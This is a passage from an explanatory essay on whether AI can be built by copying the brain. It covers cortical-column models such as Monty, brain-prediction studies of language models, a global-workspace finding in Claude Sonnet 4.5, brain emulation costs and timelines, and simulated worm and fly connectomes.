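The brain also uses little energy. It runs on about 20 watts, so twenty years of its activity take roughly 3.5 megawatt-hours. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, estimated that training the 2020 language model GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because one training run produces a model that millions of people can use, while every person has to learn to read separately.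 But most of the brain's energy supports everyday living rather than learning, so the gap in learning efficiency is still large.

### How much there would be to copy

Closing these gaps by copying the brain requires knowing how much of it matters. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, an online textbook, uses DNA to estimate this in its appendix. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 125 million places. Each place holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the difference is about 250 million bits. If half of that concerns the brain, 125 million bits separate a chimpanzee's brain design from a human's, about as much information as 25 million English words. Describing each of the 100 trillion connections in a human brain with ten numbers would take about 70 quadrillion bits, over half a billion times more.

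The genome therefore can't list the connections, so it must contain general rules for growing a brain that can learn. This is encouraging for functional copying, which needs only the rules. Engineers don't have a chimpanzee's brain to start from, so they have to count the whole genome. That raises the upper limit on the length of the instructions to 6 billion bits, which would still fit easily on a phone. But short instructions can be hard to discover, and these depend on living cells to carry them out, so their length is a poor guide to how many years it would take to work them out.

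It also leaves open whether the rules are simple. Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That region developed groups of cells that each responded to lines at one angle, arranged much as in a normal visual cortex but less tidily. The ferrets could also learn to use the region to respond to lights. This suggests that different parts of the cortex share a way of learning, although the tests of the ferrets' sight were crude.

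Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought there was no such single principle. He pointed to the brain's hundreds of differently structured regions and held that intelligence comes from many different mechanisms. According to the textbook, different regions might still arise from common rules, as the different motions of comets and planets all come from gravity. That is possible, but the comparison doesn't make it likely. If Minsky was right, functional copying will take a long time.

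### Cortical columns and Monty

The most developed attempt to copy a single principle is the Thousand Brains Project, led by the entrepreneur and neuroscience theorist Jeff Hawkins. It builds on Vernon Mountcastle's proposal that the cortex repeats one basic circuit, the cortical column. In Hawkins's theory, each column learns models of whole objects by recording what it senses at each location on them. In *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins proposed building AI from artificial columns, as an alternative to deep learning (the training of many-layered networks) that could also complement it. They named the first version Monty, after Mountcastle.

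To recognise a mug, Monty works roughly like this:

1. A sensor examines a small patch of the surface and reports its position, angle, curvature and colour.
2. A learning module, the copy of a column, lists the objects it might be touching, where on each one it might be, and which way each might be turned.
3. The sensor moves. Every possibility implies something about what it should find next, and the module raises or lowers its evidence for each accordingly.
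4. If a mug and a soup can are the leading candidates, the module lays its two models over each other and finds the point where they differ most, which is the mug's handle. It sends the sensor there to check.
5. If there are several modules, they share their evidence. Two modules support each other only if they agree on where the object is and how it is turned, as two fingers on the same mug would.

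Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. It identified 98.6% of them in positions it had learned. When they turned the objects to new angles and added errors to the sensor readings, it identified 88.1%, and 73.1% when they also made every object the same bright blue.

They then compared Monty with vision transformers. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% of them correctly, against about 30% for a transformer with no other training. A transformer already trained on 14 million photographs learned the names as quickly as Monty but was worse at judging the objects' orientation. When the systems had to learn one object at a time, Monty retained nearly everything, while the transformer forgot most of what it had learned. Monty's training took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than the already trained transformer's.

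That last number includes all of the transformer's earlier training, which covered more than 21,000 categories, while Monty knows only 77 objects. The transformer's design also dates from 2021, so the result doesn't compare Monty with the best systems of 2025. Monty can avoid forgetting more easily because it builds a separate model for each new object. Leadholm and colleagues reply that an earlier network of this sort resisted forgetting with a fixed amount of memory, and that Monty stored only about 4 million numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million. This is a fair answer for a small number of objects, but the work of recognising an object grows in proportion to the number Monty knows, which would become a problem with all the objects in a house.

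Monty also doesn't yet implement all of the theory behind it. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) points out that Monty collects the same evidence whether a sensor meets a smooth patch, a curve and then an edge, or meets them in reverse order. Hawkins, however, considers stored sequences essential to how brains remember. The Thousand Brains Project's review of the first quarter of 2026, *2026/04* (2026), lists better modelling of objects made of parts and a working prototype in a physics simulator. Monty is good evidence that copying a column can let a system learn a narrow task quickly and with little computation, but it doesn't yet show that artificial columns can learn to do a job.

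### Learning and steering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain differently, into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In his account, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and the hippocampus, and starts life untrained, like a new neural network. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is built in advance by evolution. It supplies drives such as hunger, pain and an interest in other people.

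When a toddler touches a hot stove, the steering subsystem supplies the pain and the learning subsystem learns to avoid stoves, so the genome doesn't have to contain anything about stoves. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a related proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions (measures of error that learning tries to reduce), which train different parts of the cortex in what the animal needs to know. Newborns' interest in faces might be an example. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* mentions that babies only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face, which would give them plenty of practice with real faces.

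In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that engineers need to know far less to build a brain-like AGI than to understand the brain. He compares this to training a convolutional network, which people can do without explaining what every unit in the trained network is for. If he is right, a machine could learn most of the brain's complexity for itself. In *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he also argues that today's language models are not AGI, because they have large gaps in planning and carrying out long projects on their own.

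His division fits the ferret experiment and the size of the genome, but he hasn't built a system that would test this theory of the brain. Even if the cortex learns from scratch, someone still has to find its learning algorithm and write down drives that lead to sensible behaviour. Nobody knows how many of a child's abilities depend on getting those drives exactly right.

### Brain-like chips and artificial beavers

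Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's hardware rather than how it learns. An ordinary computer constantly moves data between its memory and its processor, and most of its circuits follow a steady clock. A neuromorphic chip places memory next to its artificial neurons, which send a signal only when they spike, so inactive parts of the chip use little energy.

Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts. That is about ten thousand times as much power per neuron as a human brain uses, and its neurons are much simpler than real ones. Its chips can still use less energy than ordinary ones. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a small language model to the chip used in Hala Point. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small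 graphics processor, with half the energy. This is useful engineering, but it doesn't make a language model think any more like a person.

Some neuroscientists want a broader exchange between neuroscience and AI, which they call NeuroAI. Zador and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, argued that AI should first match what animals can do with their bodies. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. They reasoned that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and language appeared only at the end. Language models have learned these skills in nearly the opposite order. They can explain how to build a dam but can't pick up a branch, which shows that AI can reach human-level skill with language before it has an animal's physical skills. Strong AI may still need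 those physical skills for the many jobs that involve handling objects.

### Predicting brain activity

If AI systems develop brain-like structures anyway, engineers have less reason to copy them. Yamins and colleagues (2014) tested this for vision by training networks to recognise objects and comparing them with neurons in monkeys shown the same pictures. The best network's top layer accounted for about half of the predictable variation in a high-level visual area, although it had not been trained to match neurons. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict neurons better. But the networks' layout was already based on Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual system, so the resemblance was partly copied. It may also not extend to learning. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) reports that backpropagation, the standard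 method for training neural networks, does not match the order in which the brain responds to images.

Language models are a better test, because nobody designed the transformer after the brain's language areas. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. They gave each model the same sentences, fitted a formula that predicted the brain's response from the activity of the model's units, and tested the formula on sentences they had held back. In brain scans of people reading short passages, the best models predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the scans. Models that were better at guessing the next word were generally better at predicting the brain's response.

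In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi and colleagues (2024) identified a serious problem with these scores. Brain scans change slowly, so sentences read one after another produce similar scans whatever their content. The earlier tests had divided sentences at random, so a held-back sentence often had neighbours among those used to fit the formula. This is like predicting the temperature at noon from the temperatures at eleven and one, which requires no understanding of weather. When sentences were divided this way, a trivial measure of closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did.

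Feghhi and colleagues held back whole stretches of text instead. Untrained language models, which had done surprisingly well before, now predicted nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage could explain. For trained models, these and the meanings of individual words explained most of the score, while context and sentence structure added a little. Some similarity between language models and brains survives this correction, but it is mostly what one would expect of any two systems that represent word meanings.

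### A workspace that nobody designed

Other studies look inside AI models for structures that theories of the brain describe. Global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes that work mostly on their own. Scientific American compares consciousness, on this theory, to a staff meeting where one process can share information with all the others. This shared information is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while balance and breathing continue without it. Some engineers have deliberately built such a workspace into AI. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something similar appears in language models without anyone building it in.

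They studied models made by Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. A transformer passes a long list of numbers, its internal state, through a series of layers, and chooses its next word from the final state. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change at a middle layer affects the final state, then averaged the result over a thousand texts and over all later positions in each:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(middle)

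Here h is the internal state. Combining J with the rule the model uses to choose words gives each word a direction in the middle layer. A change along that direction makes the model more likely to say the word at some point. The model strongly uses only about 25 of these directions at any moment. The J-space is the set of states that can be built from so few directions, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

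In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. To test whether the effect depended on the J-space, they divided the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside, and swapped each at equal strength. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part, which held about 93% of the variation.

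The J-space's connection with silent reasoning is more interesting than its connection with speech, which is unsurprising because the researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words. When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the J-space contained "nine" and then "seven", though neither word appeared in the text. When they gave the model Spanish text and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it identified the language as French and gave "bonjour" as the word for hello. But it kept writing in Spanish, just as a person can follow the rules of grammar without thinking about them.

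Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) consider the finding a landmark because training produced the division even though the architecture didn't contain it. They also describe large differences between the model and the brain. The brain keeps its workspace active by sending signals in loops, while a transformer passes them forward through its layers. Information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, and Gurnee and colleagues have only partly shown this in the model. People can hold about three or four things in mind, while the model's 25 words seem to amount to around six separate ideas.

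Since Anthropic was studying its own models, independent checks matter. The same commentary includes one by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on another developer's openly available model. Calling this a second invention of the workspace may also be misleading, because language models, unlike octopuses, learn from people. Their training data is human writing, which consists of thoughts that people were able to put into words, and a model trained to continue it might pick up the structure of human reasoning from the text. The model would still have gained that structure without copying any anatomy, but perhaps only because human brains had already developed it.

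### Whether the rest must be copied

Researchers who want to copy more of the brain can point out that it has the abilities current systems lack. A person can learn a colleague's name after hearing it once without forgetting their own phone number. Engineers have good reason to study how synapses make this possible before trying to invent another way. The brain also achieves general intelligence on 20 watts, so designers know that an efficient solution exists and have more reason to keep searching for one.

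Even if an AI needs this ability, it may not need the brain's mechanism for it. Notes, databases and better management of a model's context can serve some of the functions of memory, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that such additions can make a big difference. They may not be enough for skills that improve with months of practice, which people can't acquire from notes either. Those skills are a reason to want some form of continual learning, but it could be one that no animal uses.

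*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the disagreement using a family tree of AI designs. Today's chatbots share recent ancestors, such as the transformer, and older ones, such as the many-layered neural network. If AGI needs a new idea, it could branch off anywhere on this tree. The essay predicts that it will at least use neural networks, since the brain is one. On this view, "current systems" and "something like the brain" overlap, and a transformer with fast weights would be a bit of both.

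The history supports the view that the brain shows only that a solution exists. Its visual layout helped networks until they had enough data to do without it, and its reward signal matched a rule that engineers had already found. The transformer achieved more than either while copying hardly any of the brain's anatomy. There may still be some mechanism that engineers can find only by studying neurons. Good evidence of one would be a brain-like system that beat the best mainstream system of the same year at a broad range of tasks, with the same data and computing power. Monty has passed a narrower test, beating an older vision model at recognising 77 household objects.

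## Copying a specific brain by scanning, modelling and running it

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought brain emulation had an advantage over artificial intelligence. It had a well-defined goal that people could apparently reach by extending existing technology, whereas nobody in AI could measure how far they were from success. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, but the steps in their roadmap have changed little:

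1. Preserve the brain so that its structure stops changing.
2. Cut it into very thin slices, or soak it in a gel that makes it swell.
3. Image all of it finely enough to see the synapses.
4. Trace each neuron through the images and find its connections.
5. Work out how each cell and synapse behaves.
6. Run the result as a program, with a simulated body in simulated surroundings.

Zanichelli and colleagues add the task of recording the animal's neural activity while it is still alive. This helps with the fifth step because the recordings show how neurons behave as well as where they lie. Researchers can also check the finished model against the recordings.

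### Preserving and imaging the tissue

In the most thorough laboratory method for preserving a brain, aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, researchers lock the tissue in place with chemicals called fixatives, then store the brain in the cold. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie write in *What are memories made of?* (2025) that this preserves the connectome and probably the positions of proteins and fats, but stops all electrical activity. They also warn that a donated human brain usually deteriorates before anyone can preserve it.

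The gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, so researchers have mostly used electron microscopes. The researchers divide the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and build a three-dimensional picture from cubes, or voxels, about 10 nanometres across.

At 10 nanometres per voxel side, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. At one byte per voxel, that is a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Images of a mouse brain, which is about 500 mm³, would therefore take up half an exabyte (half a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes, over two thousand times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same totals. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates the world's total digital storage at tens or hundreds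 of zettabytes, so the images of one person's brain would fill a noticeable share of it.

Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for the brains of worms and fruit flies. The largest piece of mouse brain they have mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain.

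### How long the scanning would take

Suppose 20 electron microscopes, running day and night, need four years to image a mouse brain. That is 80 microscope-years. (A 2023 Wellcome Trust report allowed about five years, according to Maximilian Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an article for Asimov Press by the doctor who led the 2025 survey.) A human brain of 1.2 million mm³ is 2,400 times larger:

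80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

A thousand microscopes would take nearly two centuries.

Expansion microscopy lets researchers use cheaper light microscopes. They soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. If the tissue swells twentyfold in every direction, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to separate them. Schons calculates that a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes, so a laboratory would have to process it in blocks.

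Expansion doesn't automatically save time. With one recent method, a microscope needed 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed it would get through about 1.35 mm³ in a year. Some newer light microscopes collect data 56 times as fast, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing neurons. If engineers could combine that speed with the finer resolution, expansion would beat electron microscopy easily:

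| Method | Mouse (microscope-years) | Human (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes | 80 | about 190,000 |
| Expansion, at the demonstrated speed | about 370 | about 890,000 |
| Expansion, with optics 56 times faster | about 7 | about 16,000 |

The fastest of these microscopes cost up to $250,000 each. About $4 billion, a sum governments sometimes spend on science, would buy 16,000 of them, which could scan a human brain in a year. Staining the tissue several times to show more kinds of molecule would multiply the imaging time. Scanning the brain with electron microscopes instead would take 190,000 microscope-years, which is unrealistic.

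### Tracing the neurons

The Wellcome report estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the traced wiring would cost $7–21 billion. A program follows each neuron from one slice to the next, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together. People then have to find and correct these mistakes, which takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron.

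Long neurons are the hardest to trace because errors accumulate. Suppose a program makes one mistake per 100,000 slices, and each slice is 30 nanometres thick. A nerve fibre a millimetre long crosses about 33,000 slices, and the program has a 72% chance of tracing it without a mistake. For a fibre a centimetre long, the chance is under 4%. A program that looks nearly perfect on a small sample can therefore fail on most of the long connections in a human brain.

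Google Research's tracing program PATHFINDER learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of corrected examples, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. Schons estimates that it makes proofreading 84 times faster. That would reduce the proofreading for a mouse brain from the Wellcome report's estimate of about 100,000 person-years to roughly 1,200. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume and would still need nearly 3 million person-years, so copying one would require eliminating almost all manual proofreading.

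The research organisation E11 Bio hopes to achieve this by labelling the neurons. Its researchers genetically engineer each neuron to make a random selection from 20 proteins, which they later reveal with coloured antibodies. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ possible selections, or about a million. Two fragments with different selections can't belong to the same neuron, so the tracing program can detect its own mistakes. This is practical in laboratory mice but would be much harder in humans, because the neurons would have to be engineered while the person was still alive.

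The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. For rodents, proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. Mapping a whole brain for about a billion dollars would require the full cost to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Schons sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Researchers quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* expect a mouse brain map to take another 10 to 15 years.

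### Recording a living brain

Mapping a dead brain is getting easier much faster than recording a living one. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody has recorded the whole brain of any animal at single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. The worm has only 300 neurons, but it swings its head and twists its body so quickly that the software loses track of which neuron is which. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in mice, less than 2% of the total, and at most around a thousand in people.

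Those recordings are also slow. Microscopes can follow a million mouse neurons at about 20 readings per second each, or 20 million readings per second in total. To catch every spike, Schons wants 200 readings per second from every neuron. That would take 14 billion readings per second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human, or 700 and 860,000 times the present rate. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If this continued, it would reach the rate needed for a whole mouse brain in about 40 years and for a human brain in about 85.

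Even that is probably too optimistic, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage whatever they pass through. Schons suspects that whole-brain recording in mice may come late this century, if ever, and that for humans it may take centuries or be impossible.

Schons therefore wants to avoid recording most of the brain. Researchers would record small pieces of many animals' brains, map the same pieces after death, and train a program to predict the activity from the map. Speech-recognition programs learned in a similar way from recordings paired with transcripts. There is some evidence that this could work. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength. But a modeller needs to know more than strength, and the first cubic millimetre of mouse brain to be both recorded and mapped cost about $100 million. Schons calls the idea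 speculative and doesn't know how many such pieces it would take.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even with a map showing that neuron A connects to neuron B, a modeller still needs to know whether A makes B more or less likely to fire, how strongly and quickly it affects B, and how many other signals B needs before it fires. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, so two synapses that look alike in these images may contain different receptors and respond differently. Expansion microscopy reveals more of the chemistry because antibodies can label particular proteins in the swollen tissue.

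Other influences on neurons act outside the wiring. Hormones and neuromodulators such as dopamine spread through the tissue and change the responses of many neurons at once. Glial cells, which support neurons, may also affect what neurons compute. Nobody can yet track all these influences across a brain, and most models leave them out.

Recordings of neural activity can fill some of the gaps, but they are often not enough. If neurons A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. To find out, researchers have to silence A and see whether B still fires, which they can do with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. A realistic model neuron can also have thousands of adjustable numbers, and many different settings may fit the same recording but produce different behaviour in a new situation.

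Nobody has managed to emulate the worm, although its wiring has been available for decades. Davy Deng, a neuroscience student quoted by the McGovern Institute, concludes from this that the wiring alone doesn't contain enough information. He would add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it moves around.

A model can match a human brain's size long before it matches what is inside it. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a program with 86 billion simplified neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain. They based its wiring on an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI can't show individual neurons, so they guessed the rest. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The model ran 120 times slower than real time. It was an impressive test of a supercomputer, but it copied hardly anything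 about the researcher's brain except its general layout.

### Learning after the scan

The update rules are probably the hardest part of the model to get right, because a brain changes on many timescales. A neuron responds to a signal within milliseconds. Its synapses may strengthen or weaken for a few seconds, while other changes take minutes or hours to develop and last much longer. Synapses also grow and disappear over days and weeks. Scientists have tested the equations for the fast responses for decades, but understand the slow changes much less well.

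The scanning methods destroy the tissue, so they can show a synapse only once and don't help much in learning how it changes. Researchers can instead grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and preserve them at different moments. But the neurons take months to mature and may not behave in a dish as they would in a brain.

A modeller could leave out the slow changes and keep every synapse fixed. If she emulated an accountant this way and got everything else right, the emulation might talk sensibly for some minutes and add up a column of figures, since the activity of its neurons could hold the running total. But it would not remember this the next day, and it would never get better with practice. Strong AI has to be able to learn a new trade, so this emulation wouldn't qualify. Today's language models have a similar weakness, but they are already available and much cheaper.

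Roughly correct rules might not be good enough either. Even an error too small to cause seizures might affect the emulation's mood or memory, much as benzodiazepines impair the formation of new memories but leave nearly all the brain's wiring unchanged. But the rules probably vary much less between people than the wiring does. If so, scientists could work out most of them once and use them in every human emulation.

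### Keeping one person's memories

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many animals. An emulation meant to preserve a particular person can't be built this way. If Ann's memory of her grandmother's kitchen depends on the strengths of certain synapses, replacing those strengths with typical values would erase the memory.

Copying Ann's brain also allows only one attempt, because the scan destroys the brain. If a laboratory scans a mouse and then discovers that it should have stained for another protein, it can scan another mouse.

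There is good evidence that a preserved brain could still contain memories. During some operations, surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their old memories when they recover. Long-term memory must therefore depend on something that persists without electrical activity. Of the 312 neuroscientists who responded to a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues in 2024, 70.5% agreed that this is mainly the pattern and strength of connections between neurons.

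They did not agree on how much detail a scan would need. A majority thought reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules, which no connectome yet includes. Most thought the atoms within those molecules wouldn't matter. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and perhaps reviving people, likewise holds that an emulation needn't copy everything down to atoms or quantum states.

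Participants also estimated the chance that someone could, in theory, emulate a particular animal from its preserved brain and reproduce its long-term memories. The median estimate was 40% if scientists had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had recorded that animal's own brain cells before it died. Neuroscientists seem to be divided on the easier question of whether a preserved brain would keep *any* memories that someone could decode. The median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

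### When it might happen

The same survey asked when somebody would first emulate each species. The median participant gave these years:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for humans look more precise than they are. Participants had to choose from a list, and 2125 was the only option between 2095 and 2150. Response rates were also low, at 12% among memory researchers and 7% among people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. But the invitation didn't mention emulation, so it shouldn't have attracted enthusiasts in particular.

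Schons is much more optimistic. He estimates that a convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both estimates assume that researchers first emulate an animal with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young fish, a step he expects to take three to eight years. The costs could easily be ten times higher, he says, and the mouse emulation could take ten years longer. The human one could take 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range to nearly 2100.

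His budget also depends on prices continuing to fall. Elsewhere in the article, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion, a thousand times the expected cost of a mouse connectome. That is more than he budgets for the whole human emulation, which includes the connectome.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote that human emulation is "likely a few decades away". This isn't independent support for Schons, because the institute was describing the survey he led, which one of its scientists co-authored. The larger disagreement, between his estimate of the late 2040s and the neuroscientists' estimate of 2125, comes partly from different definitions. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for an emulation whose behaviour nobody could tell apart from the original animal's, while Schons means a generic brain, which could reasonably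 be expected decades earlier.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that anyone proposing an untried technology should list its untested assumptions and experiments that could disprove them. For human emulation, the first big experiment is emulating a fly or a fish. If nobody has convincingly emulated either by the mid-2030s, Schons's later dates will have to be pushed back too. Human emulation in the 2030s looks very unlikely on any of these estimates.

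### Whether AGI will come first

Even Schons's optimistic date is in the late 2040s, so anyone who expects AGI by 2040 should expect it to come from another method. Emulation currently receives few resources. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and that all basic neuroscience receives about half a billion dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI.

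Progress in neuroscience might also help other kinds of AI before it makes emulation possible. An emulation that can learn needs the brain's update rules. Once scientists published those rules, engineers could try them in an artificial network without waiting for anyone to scan a brain. If those rules were all that strong AI still lacked, functional copying would probably arrive before emulation.

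Better AI should also speed up emulation, especially the tracing and modelling. But Schons doubts it can speed up the whole process, because chemicals take time to soak into tissue and many steps must be done in sequence. Researchers would also want to test the full method on mice before destroying a human brain. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would probably take at least another year.

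Emulation could still come first if AI stopped improving well short of human level, either because its methods reached a limit or because governments banned further development but allowed neuroscience to continue. Spending as much on emulation as on AI would also help, since it could buy thousands of microscopes at once. The most useful scientific surprise would be a program that could reliably predict what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, because it could replace whole-brain recording, the step least likely to work in people. Without such a program, emulation would come first only if AI were delayed for decades.

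## What the copied brains of worms and flies have shown

Researchers have used the connectomes of worms and fruit flies to build programs that crawl, walk, groom and eat in virtual worlds. To find out how much of this behaviour comes from the connectome, they have to change the wiring and see how the behaviour changes, but few have done this.

### The worm

Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* long before OpenWorm, an international collaboration, set out to simulate the whole animal. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) explain in *OpenWorm* that the project built its simulator in modules so that researchers could improve one part without rebuilding the rest. A second paper, also called *OpenWorm* (2018), describes how the project joined a model of the neurons to a model of the worm's soft body in a fluid or gel. The team wanted biologists to be able to test ideas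 on the simulated worm, for instance by deleting connections, alongside experiments on real worms.

A Chinese team led by Lei Ma published a more detailed model, BAAIWorm, in December 2024. It divides each neuron into many compartments, and its body has 96 muscles. The neurons respond to a virtual food source by contracting the muscles, which moves the worm and changes what the neurons sense. According to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the model reproduces the way worms move, and changing its synapses changes the movement. But its senses are simplified, and it doesn't simulate most of what real worms do, such as mating, laying eggs and learning which smells to avoid.

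Ma's team couldn't get everything the model needed from the connectome, so they repeatedly adjusted the strengths and delays of the connections until the model's electrical activity matched recordings from real worms. Worm neurons are also difficult to model because most of them don't fire spikes. Their activity rises and falls smoothly, so a modeller has to know how each neuron responds to a range of inputs.

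Recordings from living worms confirm that the wiring alone poorly predicts how activity spreads between neurons, partly because chemical signals also travel outside it. According to OpenWorm's *Master Reference List*, a 2013 review by Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder found that the pattern of connections is "necessary but not sufficient" for explaining brain function.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

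The fly's brain is hundreds of times larger, but a very simple model of it has worked surprisingly well. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled 127,400 neurons that differed only in their connections and the transmitter they release. The transmitter, which another program had inferred from electron microscope images, determines whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

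Each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs while its voltage constantly leaks back towards a resting level:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v_rest is −52 millivolts, and g is the input the neuron is receiving. The constants T (20 milliseconds) and τ (5 milliseconds) set how fast the voltage and the input fade, respectively. When a connected neuron spikes, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if the connection is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and returns to rest. With these values, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a resting neuron fire, though several smaller inputs in quick succession can also do so.

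The 0.275 was the only number Shiu and colleagues were free to choose. They took the others from earlier models and experiments, and didn't train the model.

Shiu and colleagues mainly tested their model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of it. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation. This result depends on the fly's actual wiring, since MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations when they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections.

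The researchers also tested the model's predictions in living flies, using light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding without fully blocking the response to strong sugar. Both predictions were right. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, through 103 and 78 synapses. Judging by those counts alone, one would probably expect both groups to activate the cell strongly. The model predicted that only the first would, and recordings confirmed this.

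### What 91% accuracy means

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with their experiments. Many of these came from a screen of 106 types of neuron, which tested whether activating each type would make the fly lift its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would do so, of which 10 did, but it missed 4 others. It was correct for 95% of the types, but since only 14 made the fly lift its proboscis, predicting "no" every time would have been correct for 87%. Finding 10 of those 14 is more impressive than the 95%. Excluding this screen, Shiu and colleagues report 84% agreement.

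These percentages measure how often the model correctly predicted particular facts about two circuits, mostly whether a neuron would respond or a behaviour would occur. They don't mean that the model reproduces 91% of what a fly's brain does. Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate. The model also leaves out learning, hunger and hormones, so its response to sugar doesn't change with how much a fly has eaten.

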